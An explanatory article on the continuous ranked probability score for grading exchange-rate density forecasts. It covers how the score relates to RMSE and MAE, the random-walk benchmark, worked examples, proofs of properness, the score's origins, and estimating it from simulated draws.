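# The continuous ranked probability score for exchange-rate density forecasts, compared with root mean squared error

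## Exchange-rate forecasts and the random walk

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a forecast given as a probability distribution by comparing the distribution with the value that later occurs. Lower scores are better. Exchange-rate forecasters use it alongside an older measure, root mean squared error (RMSE), which grades a forecast given as a single number. The two measures can rank the same models differently. Understanding why depends partly on knowing that a forecast of no change in the exchange rate is very hard to beat.

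### Rates, changes and horizons

The spot rate is the price of one currency in terms of another for near-immediate exchange. If EUR/USD is 1.10, one euro costs 1.10 dollars. The horizon of a forecast is how far ahead it is made, such as one month or twelve months.

Most models forecast the change in the logarithm of the rate. With $S_t$ for the spot rate in month $t$ and $h$ for the horizon, the log change in percent is

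$$y_{t+h} = 100 \times (\ln S_{t+h} - \ln S_t).$$

A rise from 1.10 to 1.12 dollars per euro is a log change of 1.80%, close to the ordinary percentage change of 1.82%. If the same move is quoted in euros per dollar, the ordinary change is −1.79%, while the log change only switches sign, to −1.80%. An error in log terms therefore has the same size whichever currency comes first. Log errors for the yen and the pound are also in the same units.

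Forecasting the change also makes poor models easier to spot. The level of an exchange rate tends to wander without returning to any fixed value, and because each value is close to the last, almost any forecast of the level looks accurate. Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, ran a standard statistical test for this wandering on the monthly rate between the US and Canadian dollars from 2017 to 2026. They could not reject wandering in the level (p = 0.31) but rejected it in the monthly changes (p = 0.0001). Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik (2026), in *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals*, trained machine-learning models on hourly levels of the same currency pair. Their best model accounted for 91.5% of the variation one hour ahead, while repeating the current rate accounted for 99.88%.

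### One forecast in two forms

Suppose a forecaster expects EUR/USD to end next month where it is now. Their point forecast is a single number, a change of 0%. A density forecast gives a probability distribution for the change, such as a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0% and a standard deviation of 2.5%.

The density gives the probability of any range. The chance that the change falls between −2.5% and +2.5% is about 68%; from a spot rate of 1.10, that is a range from 1.073 to 1.128. Forecasters often publish only such a range, called an interval forecast, which contains part of the information in the density. The chance that the euro loses more than 5% is about 2.3%, or one month in 44. The point forecast is the mean or median of the density, but the density cannot be recovered from the 0% point forecast alone.

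### Two averages of the error

The error of a point forecast is the actual change minus the forecast change, $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$. Over $n$ forecasts, mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2}.$$

Five invented months show how they work. All figures are in percent, and the model competes with a forecast of no change.

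| Month | Actual change | Error of no-change forecast | Squared | Model's forecast | Model's error | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | −2 | +3 | 9 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | +1 | −2 | 4 |
| 4 | +5 | +5 | 25 | +2 | +3 | 9 |
| 5 | +1 | +1 | 1 | −1 | +2 | 4 |

The no-change forecast's absolute errors add up to 10, so its MAE is 10/5 = 2.0. The model's add up to 12, for an MAE of 2.4. The squared errors add up to 32 for the no-change forecast and 30 for the model, which gives RMSEs of √6.4 = 2.53 and √6 = 2.45. The no-change forecast is therefore better on MAE but worse on RMSE. The rankings differ because squaring makes one large miss count for more than several moderate ones. Month 4 alone contributes 25 of the 32 in the no-change forecast's sum of squared errors.

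The mean of the distribution minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error. The two coincide when the distribution is symmetric, but they may differ for real currencies. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) examines the no-change forecast for several euro exchange rates. For the yen and the Australian dollar, the data were compatible with no change as a forecast of the mean but not of the median. For the US dollar, the pound and the Canadian dollar, the data were compatible with both.

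### The random walk as a benchmark

Economists call the no-change forecast the random walk. In a random walk, each new value equals the old one plus an unpredictable step, so the best guess for any future date is today's rate. A variant with drift adds a constant trend. The version without drift has nothing to estimate, which is a large part of its strength.

A fair comparison with the random walk has to be out of sample. The forecaster estimates a model on data up to some month, forecasts beyond that month, records the error, then moves forward one month and repeats. The estimation data can be a rolling window of fixed length, which drops the oldest month at each step, or an expanding window, which keeps everything. Either way, no forecast uses data from after its own date. Fit within the estimation sample is a much weaker test, since a model with enough coefficients can match the past closely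 and still forecast badly.

Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, made this test the standard one for currencies. They used monthly data from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to June 1981. Starting in November 1976 and re-estimating every model each month, they forecast the dollar against the mark, the yen, the pound and a trade-weighted basket at horizons of one to twelve months. They tested three leading economic models, which explain the exchange rate by differences between two countries in variables such as money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation. They also tested purely statistical models and the forward rate (the price agreed today for exchange at a later date).

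The economic models' forecasts require future values of money, income and other variables. Meese and Rogoff gave the models an advantage by using the values that actually occurred, but this did not help. The table shows the RMSE, approximately in percent, for a version of the three models that uses price levels in place of money supplies.

| Dollar against | Horizon | Random walk | Best of the three economic models |
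|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 month | 3.17 | 3.31 |
| Mark | 12 months | 12.98 | 15.25 |
| Yen | 1 month | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Yen | 12 months | 18.31 | 20.55 |
| Pound | 1 month | 2.56 | 2.57 |
| Pound | 12 months | 9.96 | 12.28 |
| Trade-weighted basket | 1 month | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Trade-weighted basket | 12 months | 8.65 | 9.45 |

Scattered exceptions did turn up among the many specifications they tried. One model, with past inflation standing in for expected inflation, improved on the random walk by about 2 percent for the trade-weighted dollar at twelve months. None of the exceptions held across currencies and horizons. MAE gave virtually the same rankings, with values 20 to 25 percent below the RMSEs. (For normally distributed errors the gap would be 20 percent, so there were probably a few more large misses than a bell curve allows.)

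The random walk succeeded only relative to the other models. Meese and Rogoff wrote that it "does not predict well" either, and its typical error for the yen over a year was 18%. They also did not think that exchange rates follow a random walk exactly. They argued that estimating each coefficient adds sampling error, so a restriction that is only roughly true, such as "the change is zero", can produce smaller forecast errors than an estimated model.

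Researchers spent the next thirty years trying to overturn the result. Rossi surveyed their attempts in *Exchange Rate Predictability* (2013), re-ran many of the models on newer data, and concluded that whether exchange rates are predictable depends on the predictor, the horizon, the sample period, the model and the method of evaluation. Purchasing power parity, the idea that exchange rates follow relative price levels, and the monetary models had no success at horizons under two or three years. The most promising predictors at short horizons came from Taylor rules, formulas that tie a central bank's interest rate to inflation and output.

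The Taylor-rule model's advantage over the random walk depended on the choice of test. Under a test that compensates for the noise in a model's estimated coefficients, the Taylor-rule model beat the random walk one month ahead clearly for four countries and marginally for five more. The advantage disappeared under a test that compares the forecasts as they stand. The first test may be better for finding out whether interest rates contain any information about currencies, but anyone using the forecasts has to accept the noise. Rossi found that the random walk without drift was the hardest benchmark to beat throughout. She also warned that its success does not prove that currency markets are efficient, since prices in an efficient market can still be related to economic conditions.

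The random walk remains hard to beat, even with newer methods. Agyekum and colleagues tested five machine-learning models (counting linear regression) and a seasonal smoothing method on the US–Canadian dollar rate. They used an expanding window and forecast one month ahead for the 18 months from December 2024 to May 2026. The random walk had the lowest RMSE, 0.0158 Canadian dollars, or about 1.1% of the rate, and the lowest MAE, 0.0128. Linear regression came second on RMSE (0.0197, against 0.0202 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees), but the random forest came second on MAE (0.0164, against 0.0175 for linear regression). The two measures rank these models in opposite order, as in the five-month table, but here with real data.

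Agyekum and colleagues also report a significance test in which linear regression beats the random walk, but this contradicts their own error figures. They define a positive test statistic as meaning that the model had a lower average squared error than the random walk, and linear regression's was higher. The most likely explanation is a sign mistake. They acknowledge that eighteen months is a short trial. Their monthly rates are averages of daily rates, and averaging creates a little predictability that a random walk does not have. Last month's average was therefore not the strongest no-change forecast available, but it still ranked first.

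The random walk's advantage is larger at much shorter horizons. The best models of Kodeih and colleagues had about eight times the random walk's error one hour ahead and two and a half times its error 24 hours ahead. Part of this gap arises because the data repeat the last price through weekend closures, which makes a "no change" forecast exactly right for many hours.

### What a point error leaves out

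All of these contests compare point forecasts, and RMSE depends only on the centre of each forecast. If two forecasters both centre the EUR/USD change on 0% each month, one with a standard deviation of 1% and the other with 2.5%, their RMSEs both equal the random walk's. Yet the first puts the chance of a rise of 5% or more at about one in 3.5 million, and the second at one in 44. Month 4 of the invented table had such a rise.

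A model can tie with the random walk on RMSE, or lose to it, and still describe the risk better. Abbate and Marcellino (2016), in *Point, interval and density forecasts of exchange rates with time-varying parameter models*, studied nine currencies against the US dollar between 1976 and 2015, using models whose coefficients and volatility change over time. These models did not improve the point forecasts, but their 68% and 95% intervals contained the outcome about as often as they should, while models with constant parameters produced intervals that were too wide. Currencies go through calm and turbulent years, so a model with one fixed volatility overstates the uncertainty in calm years and understates it in turbulent ones, as Marcellino and Abbate (2017) explain in *Reducing the uncertainty around exchange rate forecasts*. Flexible models can also produce unreliable intervals. Before recalibration,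 the 90% intervals from Kodeih and colleagues' models contained only 54% to 63% of outcomes when the models used the full set of predictors.

Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song (2025) observe in *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* that the literature since 1983 has concentrated on the centre of the predictive distribution, and they report economic models whose predictive distributions beat the random walk's.

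People with money or policy at stake often care more about the spread. An American importer who owes 10 million euros in a month expects to pay 11 million dollars at a forecast rate of 1.10 dollars per euro, but the importer's risk manager wants to know how much higher the bill could be. If the standard deviation is 2.5%, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the bill grows by more than about 460,000 dollars. If it is 1%, that figure is about 180,000 dollars. The point forecast is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference in risk.

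An option's value depends heavily on the spread of the forecast density. If a contract pays the excess when the euro rises by more than 3% over the month, a point forecast of no change puts its payoff at zero. Averaged over the density with a 2.5% standard deviation, the payoff is about 0.14% of the sum covered, and with a 1% standard deviation it is several hundred times smaller. Central banks also need more than a point forecast. Rossi writes that Federal Reserve staff typically hold the dollar constant in their baseline forecast, as a random walk implies, and may add scenarios in which it rises or falls. Deciding how seriously to take a scenario requires an estimate of its probability.

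The random walk's point forecast is no change, so it needs a spread before it can give probabilities. Suppose EUR/USD is at 1.10 and the question is whether it will be below 1.05 in a month, a fall of about 4.7% in log terms. With normal steps, the probability is about 3% if the monthly standard deviation is 2.5%, and about 0.1% if it is 1.5%. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) compares human forecasts with a random walk. The platform's users had given probabilities that a currency would pass some threshold, so the random walk's probabilities had to be estimated from each exchange rate's past movements, using only the data available on the day. The random walk therefore requires estimation when used as a density forecast, though not as a point forecast, and the choice of spread changes the benchmark.

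## The score for a single forecast

The EUR/USD density forecast used earlier is normal, with a mean of 0% and a standard deviation of 2.5%. If the euro then rises by 3%, the point forecast misses by 3 percentage points. Grading the whole distribution is harder because only one outcome is observed for the month. The CRPS treats that outcome as a distribution with all its probability at 3% and measures how far the forecast distribution is from it.

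### A curve against a step

The cumulative distribution function $F(u)$ gives the probability that the change will be at or below a threshold $u$. For this forecast it is a smooth curve that climbs from almost 0 at the far left, through 0.16 at −2.5%, 0.50 at 0% and 0.84 at +2.5%, to almost 1 at the far right. The outcome's function is a step, equal to 0 at every threshold below 3% and to 1 from 3% upward. If $\mathbf{1}\{y \le u\}$ stands for the step (1 when the outcome $y$ is at or below $u$, otherwise 0), the score is

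$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(u) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le u\}\right)^2 du.$$

The score is the squared vertical gap between the curve and the step, added up along the whole axis. The table shows this calculation done by hand in strips one percentage point wide, using the threshold in the middle of each strip.

| Threshold $u$ | Forecast probability of a change at or below $u$ | Step | Squared gap |
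|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.007 |
| −2.5% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.025 |
| −1.5% | 0.27 | 0 | 0.075 |
| −0.5% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.177 |
| +0.5% | 0.58 | 0 | 0.336 |
| +1.5% | 0.73 | 0 | 0.527 |
| +2.5% | 0.84 | 0 | 0.708 |
| +3.5% | 0.92 | 1 | 0.007 |
| +4.5% | 0.96 | 1 | 0.001 |

The last column adds up to 1.86, and the exact integral is 1.87. Thresholds above 3% contribute less than 0.01 in total. The rest comes from thresholds below 3%, where the forecast gave a good deal of probability to changes smaller than the one that happened.

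Each row is also a small forecast. For the question "will the change be at or below 2.5%?", the forecast probability was 0.84 and the answer was no, so the squared gap is 0.84² = 0.71. Forecasters call this the Brier score, after Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for yes-or-no events. The CRPS is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. An importer who cares about a single threshold can use the Brier score there. The CRPS suits someone who wants one score for the whole distribution, as Ruparell, Hunt, Cloke and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS*, a memo from the European weather forecasting centre ECMWF.

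The score has the same unit as the exchange-rate change. The gaps are differences between probabilities, so they have no unit, and the width of each strip is in percentage points. A score of 1.87 therefore means 1.87 percentage points. If the forecaster worked in fractions instead of percent, the score would be 0.0187.

### Distance from the outcome, less the spread

A second form of the score uses random draws from the forecast. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent draws, and let $E$ stand for the average over all possible draws. Then

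$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|.$$

The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two draws, which depends only on how spread out the forecast is. For the forecast above, the terms are 3.28 and 1.41, and the difference is again 1.87.

The proof takes only a few lines. The distance between two numbers $a$ and $b$ is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separates them, which is the same as the integral of $(\mathbf{1}\{a \le u\} - \mathbf{1}\{b \le u\})^2$. Write $H$ for the outcome's step at $u$ and $F$ for $F(u)$. Averaging over draws gives

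$$E|X - y| = \int (F - 2FH + H)\,du, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'| = \int (F - F^2)\,du.$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the integral of $F^2 - 2FH + H$. Since $H$ is always 0 or 1, $H = H^2$, so the integrand is $(F - H)^2$.

If a forecast puts all its probability on one number $\hat{y}$, every draw equals $\hat{y}$, so the second term of this form is zero and the score is the absolute error $|\hat{y} - y|$. The average CRPS of a series of point forecasts is therefore their MAE. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that this allows point forecasts and density forecasts to be compared directly.

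RMSE comes from the same construction with squared distances in place of absolute ones. For a forecast with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared distance from a draw to the outcome is $(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$. Half the average squared distance between two draws is $\sigma^2$. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the spread and leaves $(\mu - y)^2$, the squared error of the mean. The spread does not cancel with absolute distances, which is why the CRPS, unlike RMSE, responds to it.

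Squaring the gaps in the first form matters for a related reason. Without it, forecasters would get the best expected score by hiding all uncertainty. Descriptions of the CRPS, including the one by Ruparell and colleagues, sometimes call it the area between the forecast curve and the step, but that area is $E|X - y|$, or 3.28 in the example. If the true distribution has a standard deviation of 2.5%, a forecaster who states that distribution can expect an area of 2.82, while one who gives only a point forecast of 0% can expect 1.99. Under the CRPS, the expected scores are 1.41 for the full distribution and 1.99 for the point forecast.

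### A loss for every quantile

The third form uses quantiles. The quantile $q_\tau$ is the value that the change will stay at or below with probability $\tau$, so the median is $q_{0.5}$. The usual grade for a quantile forecast is the pinball loss:

$$L_\tau(q_\tau, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q_\tau) & \text{if } y \ge q_\tau \\ (1 - \tau)\,(q_\tau - y) & \text{if } y < q_\tau \end{cases}$$

For the 90% quantile, each percentage point by which the outcome ends above the quantile costs 0.9, and each point by which it ends below costs 0.1. The asymmetry makes sense, since the outcome ought to end below that quantile nine times in ten. The CRPS is twice the pinball loss, averaged over all levels:

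$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = 2\int_0^1 L_\tau(q_\tau, y)\,d\tau.$$

This follows from slicing the earlier picture horizontally, by probability level, instead of vertically, by threshold. Below the outcome the squared gap is $F(u)^2$, which equals $2\int_0^{F(u)} \tau\,d\tau$. A given level $\tau$ is included in this integral at every threshold between $q_\tau$ and $y$, a stretch of length $y - q_\tau$, so it contributes $2\tau(y - q_\tau)$ in total. Above the outcome, the same argument with $1 - \tau$ gives the other branch of the loss.

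In the running example, the 10% quantile is −3.20%, the median is 0% and the 90% quantile is +3.20%. With an outcome of +3%, their losses are 0.62, 1.50 and 0.02. Twice the median's loss is 3, the absolute error of the point forecast. The CRPS uses all the quantiles of the distribution, not only the median as MAE does. The quantile form is convenient when a forecaster publishes only a set of quantiles, although the score is then an approximation.

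### The formula for a normal forecast

Many exchange-rate models produce normal distributions, for which the integral has an exact solution. Let $z = (y - \mu)/\sigma$ be the number of standard deviations between the outcome and the forecast mean. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $\varphi$ for its density,

$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z) - 1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right].$$

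The formula follows from the form that uses random draws. The average distance between a normal draw and the outcome is $\sigma[z(2\Phi(z) - 1) + 2\varphi(z)]$. The difference between two independent draws is itself normal, with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so its average size is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. The score subtracts half of that, $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, from the first average.

For the running example, $z = 3/2.5 = 1.2$, $\Phi(1.2) = 0.885$ and $\varphi(1.2) = 0.194$. The bracket is 1.2 × 0.770 + 0.388 − 0.564 = 0.748, so the score is 2.5 × 0.748 = 1.87. The next table compares this forecast with three others also centred on 0%, for the same outcome of +3%. All figures are in percentage points.

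| Forecast | Average distance to the outcome | Half the average distance between draws | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% as a bare point forecast | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Standard deviation 1.5% | 3.03 | 0.85 | 2.18 |
| Standard deviation 2.5% | 3.28 | 1.41 | 1.87 |
| Standard deviation 4% | 4.05 | 2.26 | 1.79 |

All four forecasts have the same centre and therefore the same RMSE, but the widest has the best CRPS. A rise of 3% is a large move, and the narrower forecasts gave it little probability. The forecast with a standard deviation of 1.5% gave a 95% probability to a change of at most 2.5%, so its squared error at that threshold is 0.91. The 4% forecast gave a probability of 73%, for a squared error of 0.54. Its squared error is larger than the others' at thresholds below zero, such as −3%, but the amounts there are small (0.05, against less than 0.001 for the narrowest).

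A forecaster cannot lower the score without limit by widening the distribution. Although the formula subtracts a term for spread, the average distance to the outcome grows faster than that term. Ruparell and colleagues raise this question about very wide forecasts. For a very wide normal forecast, the average distance is about 0.80σ and the spread term about 0.56σ, so every extra percentage point of σ adds about 0.23 to the score. With the outcome at +3%, a forecast with a standard deviation of 10% scores 2.69 and one with a standard deviation of 100% scores about 23.

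For a given outcome, the σ with the lowest score is $|y - \mu|/\sqrt{\ln 2}$, or about 1.2 times the miss. The derivative of the normal formula with respect to σ is $2\varphi(z) - 1/\sqrt{\pi}$, which is zero when $z^2 = \ln 2$. For a miss of 3%, the best σ is 3.60%, with a score of 1.78. The 4% forecast did well because it happened to be close to that value. Nobody could have calculated the best σ beforehand, since it depends on the outcome.

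Had the month turned out differently, so would the ranking:

| Outcome | Bare 0% | σ = 1.5% | σ = 2.5% | σ = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| +1% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| +3% | 3.00 | 2.18 | 1.87 | 1.79 |
| +6% | 6.00 | 5.15 | 4.60 | 3.98 |

In a month with no change, the point forecast is perfect and the widest forecast scores worst. At +1%, the narrowest of the three distributions scores best. The σ = 2.5% forecast is never the best in any row, yet it could be the correct one. If the euro's monthly changes really follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5%, the 1.5% forecast still scores better than the correct one whenever the change is smaller than about 1.6% in either direction, which happens in 48% of months. The 4% forecast scores better than the correct one whenever the change is larger than about 2.65%, which happens in 29%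 of months. The correct forecast scores best of the three in only the remaining 23%. A single month's CRPS is therefore almost useless for choosing between models.

In the last row, where the absolute error is 6, the 1.5% forecast scores 5.15, which is the error minus 0.85 for the forecast's spread. Gneiting (2004) notes in *Assessing Probabilistic Forecasts of Continuous Weather Variables* that the CRPS of a normal forecast grows in proportion to the miss once the miss is large. One extreme month therefore has much less weight in an average CRPS than in RMSE.

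### Why the true distribution wins on average

The correct forecast lost most individual months in the example, but it has the lowest score on average. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Let $S(P, y)$ be the score of forecast $P$ when $y$ occurs, with lower better, and let $S(P, Q)$ be its expected value when outcomes come from the distribution $Q$. In the definition that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) give in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a score is proper if

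$$S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q)$$

for all $P$ and $Q$. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$. $Q$ can be the distribution that really generates exchange-rate changes, in which case the definition concerns the choice between models. It can also be what a forecaster privately believes, and then the definition concerns honesty. A bank analyst who believes in a standard deviation of 2.5%, and whose bonus depends on a strictly proper score, expects to do worse by reporting any other distribution.

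The proof for the CRPS starts at a single threshold. Suppose the outcome falls at or below $u$ with true probability $g$, and the forecast probability is $f$. The squared gap is $(1 - f)^2$ with probability $g$ and $f^2$ with probability $1 - g$. Its expected value is

$$g(1 - f)^2 + (1 - g)f^2 = (f - g)^2 + g(1 - g).$$

Adding this up over all thresholds, with $G$ for the true cumulative distribution function, gives

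$$E\left[\text{CRPS}(F, Y)\right] = \int \left(F(u) - G(u)\right)^2 du + \int G(u)\left(1 - G(u)\right) du.$$

The second integral does not depend on the forecast. The first cannot be negative and is zero only if the forecast curve matches the true one, so any other forecast has a higher expected score. *Distributional regression with reject option* (2025) gives the same split, with the first integral named divergence and the second entropy.

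The entropy term is the lowest expected score any forecaster can achieve, even one who knows the true distribution. For a normal distribution it is $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 1.41 percentage points if monthly changes have a standard deviation of 2.5%. A CRPS is therefore hard to interpret without a benchmark, because it depends on the currency's volatility as well as the quality of the forecast.

Gneiting and Raftery state that the CRPS is proper for every distribution on the real line but strictly proper only among distributions with a finite mean. With an infinite mean, the entropy term can be infinite, so that honest and dishonest forecasts have the same infinite expected score. This should rarely matter for exchange-rate forecasts. The Student t distribution, a common choice for variables with occasional very large moves, has a finite mean when its degrees of freedom exceed one.

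The linear score grades a density forecast by the height of its density at the outcome, with higher better. Gneiting and Raftery show that this score is improper. In the currency example, with true changes normal and a standard deviation of 2.5%, the honest forecast has an expected linear score of 0.113. A forecaster who instead reports that the change is certain to lie between −1.25% and +1.25%, with all values in between equally likely, has an expected score of 0.153, even though the outcome would fall outside that range in 62% of months. Taking the logarithm of the density gives the log score, which is proper.

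Another improper score adds the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean. Extra variance always raises the penalty, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting a single number, the mean of their own distribution, however uncertain they are.

Squared error, by contrast, is proper but not strictly proper when treated as a score for distributions. No forecast has a lower expected squared error than the true mean, but every distribution with that mean gets the same expected score as the true one.

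A strictly proper score guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score. No exchange-rate model is exactly right, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with infinite data. They conclude that the choice of score should depend on what the forecasts are for.

### Origins of the score

The CRPS came from work on eliciting probabilities from experts. In *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976), Matheson and Winkler wanted to reward people for revealing their real probabilities for a quantity that can take any value, when most existing scores dealt with separate events or categories. *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions* (1973), their earlier report, explains the reasoning. An experimenter could pick a threshold, ask for the probability that the quantity will fall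 below it, and pay by a score for yes-or-no events, such as Brier's, but the payment would then depend heavily on an arbitrary threshold. Matheson and Winkler therefore integrated the payment over all thresholds.

Matheson and Winkler also let the experimenter weight some thresholds more heavily than others, for instance to focus on a region of special interest. Equal weights and the quadratic yes-or-no score give the CRPS with its sign reversed, because the two were designing payments and wanted higher to be better. They had already split the expected payment into two terms, which they described as rewarding honesty and rewarding expertise or sharpness.

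The report contains a second family of scores, based on the problem of a newspaper seller who must order copies before knowing how many customers will come. The seller loses money on each unsold copy and each missed sale. If the two losses are equal, the best order is the median of the demand distribution; if a missed sale costs nine times as much as an unsold copy, it is the 90% quantile. The seller's loss is the pinball loss, up to a constant factor. Matheson and Winkler called the two families "completely different". They do differ in general, but averaging the pinball loss evenly over all quantiles gives half the CRPS, so the families have this one score in common.

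Part of the motivation for the CRPS was that existing scores for continuous forecasts depended on the density at the exact outcome and ignored the probability placed nearby. The CRPS accounts for how far the probability lies from the outcome. Suppose one forecaster spreads all the probability evenly between 2.0% and 2.5%, another spreads it evenly between −5.0% and −4.5%, and the euro then rises by 3%. Both gave zero density to the outcome, but their CRPS values are 0.67 and 7.67 because the first forecaster was much closer.

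The word "ranked" refers to the ranked probability score, which meteorologists had been using since 1969. It scores forecasts over ordered categories, such as "fall, little change, rise", by adding up squared gaps between cumulative probabilities across the categories. Matheson and Winkler showed that their method reproduces this score when it puts equal weight on each of a finite set of thresholds. The continuous version is the limit as the categories become infinitely narrow.

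The score's origin is less clear than the usual citation suggests. A footnote in the 1973 report mentions a personal communication from Brown, who had reached an apparently equivalent rule by a different method. Three decades later, Gneiting described the origins as "unclear" and listed Matheson and Winkler alongside work by Staël von Holstein (1977) and Unger (1985). Gneiting and Raftery cite Matheson and Winkler and a 2000 paper by Hersbach for interpreting the CRPS as an integral of Brier scores. They also count Hersbach's paper among those that revived atmospheric scientists' interest in the score.

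Gneiting and Raftery made the score easier to use. They explained that a lack of exact formulas had limited its use because users had to compute the integral numerically. They derived the formula for normal forecasts from the form with random draws, and noted that when no formula exists, random numbers drawn from the forecast can be used instead. Their report became a 2007 article in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. They define the CRPS with the opposite sign, so that higher is better, and readers need to reverse the sign of their formulas before comparing results with studies in which lower is better.

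Because the CRPS uses cumulative probabilities, it can also score forecasts that have no ordinary density. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of rainfall, where a forecast may put a large probability on exactly zero. Similarly, for a currency that a central bank holds at a fixed rate, a sensible forecast might give a 90% chance of no change and spread the other 10% over possible devaluations. The cumulative distribution function then has a jump at zero, and the CRPS formula applies unchanged.

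## Computing the score and averaging it over time

A single month's CRPS is a poor guide to a model's quality, so researchers score many months and compare the averages. Those averages depend on how a researcher re-estimates the model, calculates each score and defines the exchange-rate change. Some of these choices change the result by one or two percent, about as much as most of Fan and colleagues' models improve on the random walk.

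### Moving through the sample

Suppose a researcher has $T$ months of data and keeps the first $T_0$ for the initial estimate. The out-of-sample procedure is the same as for RMSE, but each forecast is now a distribution. With data up to month $t$, the researcher forecasts the distribution $F_{t+h|t}$ of the change at horizon $h$ and records its CRPS against the change that occurred, $y_{t+h}$. The starting month $t$ runs from $T_0$ to $T - h$, because later forecasts have no outcome yet. That leaves $T - T_0 - h + 1$ scores, and the model's result is their average:

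$$\overline{\text{CRPS}} = \frac{1}{T - T_0 - h + 1}\sum_{t=T_0}^{T-h} \text{CRPS}(F_{t+h|t},\, y_{t+h}).$$

Fan and colleagues have 330 months of data on the pound–dollar rate, from January 1990 to June 2017, and use an initial sample of 130 months. One month ahead, their first forecast is for November 2000 and the average covers 200 scores. Twelve months ahead, the formula gives 189 scores, but their tables show 200 at every horizon, and the random walk's log scores add up to almost the same total at twelve months as at one. They therefore probably kept the target months fixed and made the first long-horizon forecasts before October 2000. Either approach is legitimate, but the averages at different horizons cover the same period only if the target months are fixed.

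An expanding window suits a stable relationship because more data makes the coefficient estimates less noisy. A rolling window adapts faster when the relationship changes. Fan and colleagues tried an expanding window and rolling windows of 100 and 50 months for their simple linear models. At the four horizons they tabulate, the choice changed a model's average CRPS by at most 0.0033, on scores of about 0.52. But twelve months ahead, their linear monetary model was slightly worse than the random walk with an expanding window and slightly better with a 50-month one.

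Long horizons make it easy to use future data by accident. A regression that predicts the exchange-rate change over the next twelve months from current interest rates is estimated on pairs of past interest rates and the changes that followed. In month $t$, the newest complete pair has an interest rate from month $t - 12$. A researcher who includes every pair with an interest rate dated up to month $t$ will use outcomes from up to a year in the future. Fan and colleagues estimate only on pairs with known outcomes, then simulate the model's changing coefficients and volatility forward to month $t$.

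### Scoring simulated draws

The exact formula for a normal forecast makes scoring quick, and similar formulas exist for many other distributions. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) describes a free software package that contains them, including one for the Student t distribution. But forecasts from many exchange-rate models have no such formula. In a model with stochastic volatility, next month's volatility is uncertain, so the forecast blends many normal distributions with different spreads.

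Researchers usually simulate such a forecast. Fan and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which generates a long sequence of plausible sets of parameter values. They discard the first 30,000 sets, then keep every fifth until they have 4,000. They simulate one possible exchange-rate change from each set, and the 4,000 changes approximate the forecast distribution.

With $m$ draws $X_1, \dots, X_m$, the simplest estimate of the CRPS replaces the two expected distances in its definition with averages over the draws:

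$$\text{CRPS}_{\text{plug-in}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|y - X_i| - \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i,\,j=1}^{m}|X_i - X_j|.$$

This is the exact CRPS of a staircase-shaped forecast that gives each draw a probability of $1/m$. For example, with four draws of −2%, −1%, +1% and +2% and an outcome of +3%, the average distance to the outcome is (5 + 4 + 2 + 1)/4 = 3. The six distances between different draws add up to 14, and the double sum counts each twice, so the second term is 28/32 = 0.875. The score is 3 − 0.875 = 2.125.

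The double sum also pairs each draw with itself, at a distance of zero. Those $m$ extra zeros make the draws look less spread out than the distribution they came from, which leaves the score too high. The corrected formula divides by the number of pairs of different draws:

$$\text{CRPS}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|y - X_i| - \frac{1}{2m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}|X_i - X_j|.$$

In the example, the second term becomes 28/24 = 1.17 and the score becomes 1.83. The normal forecast with a standard deviation of 2.5% scores 1.87 for the same outcome, although such close agreement is partly luck with only four draws.

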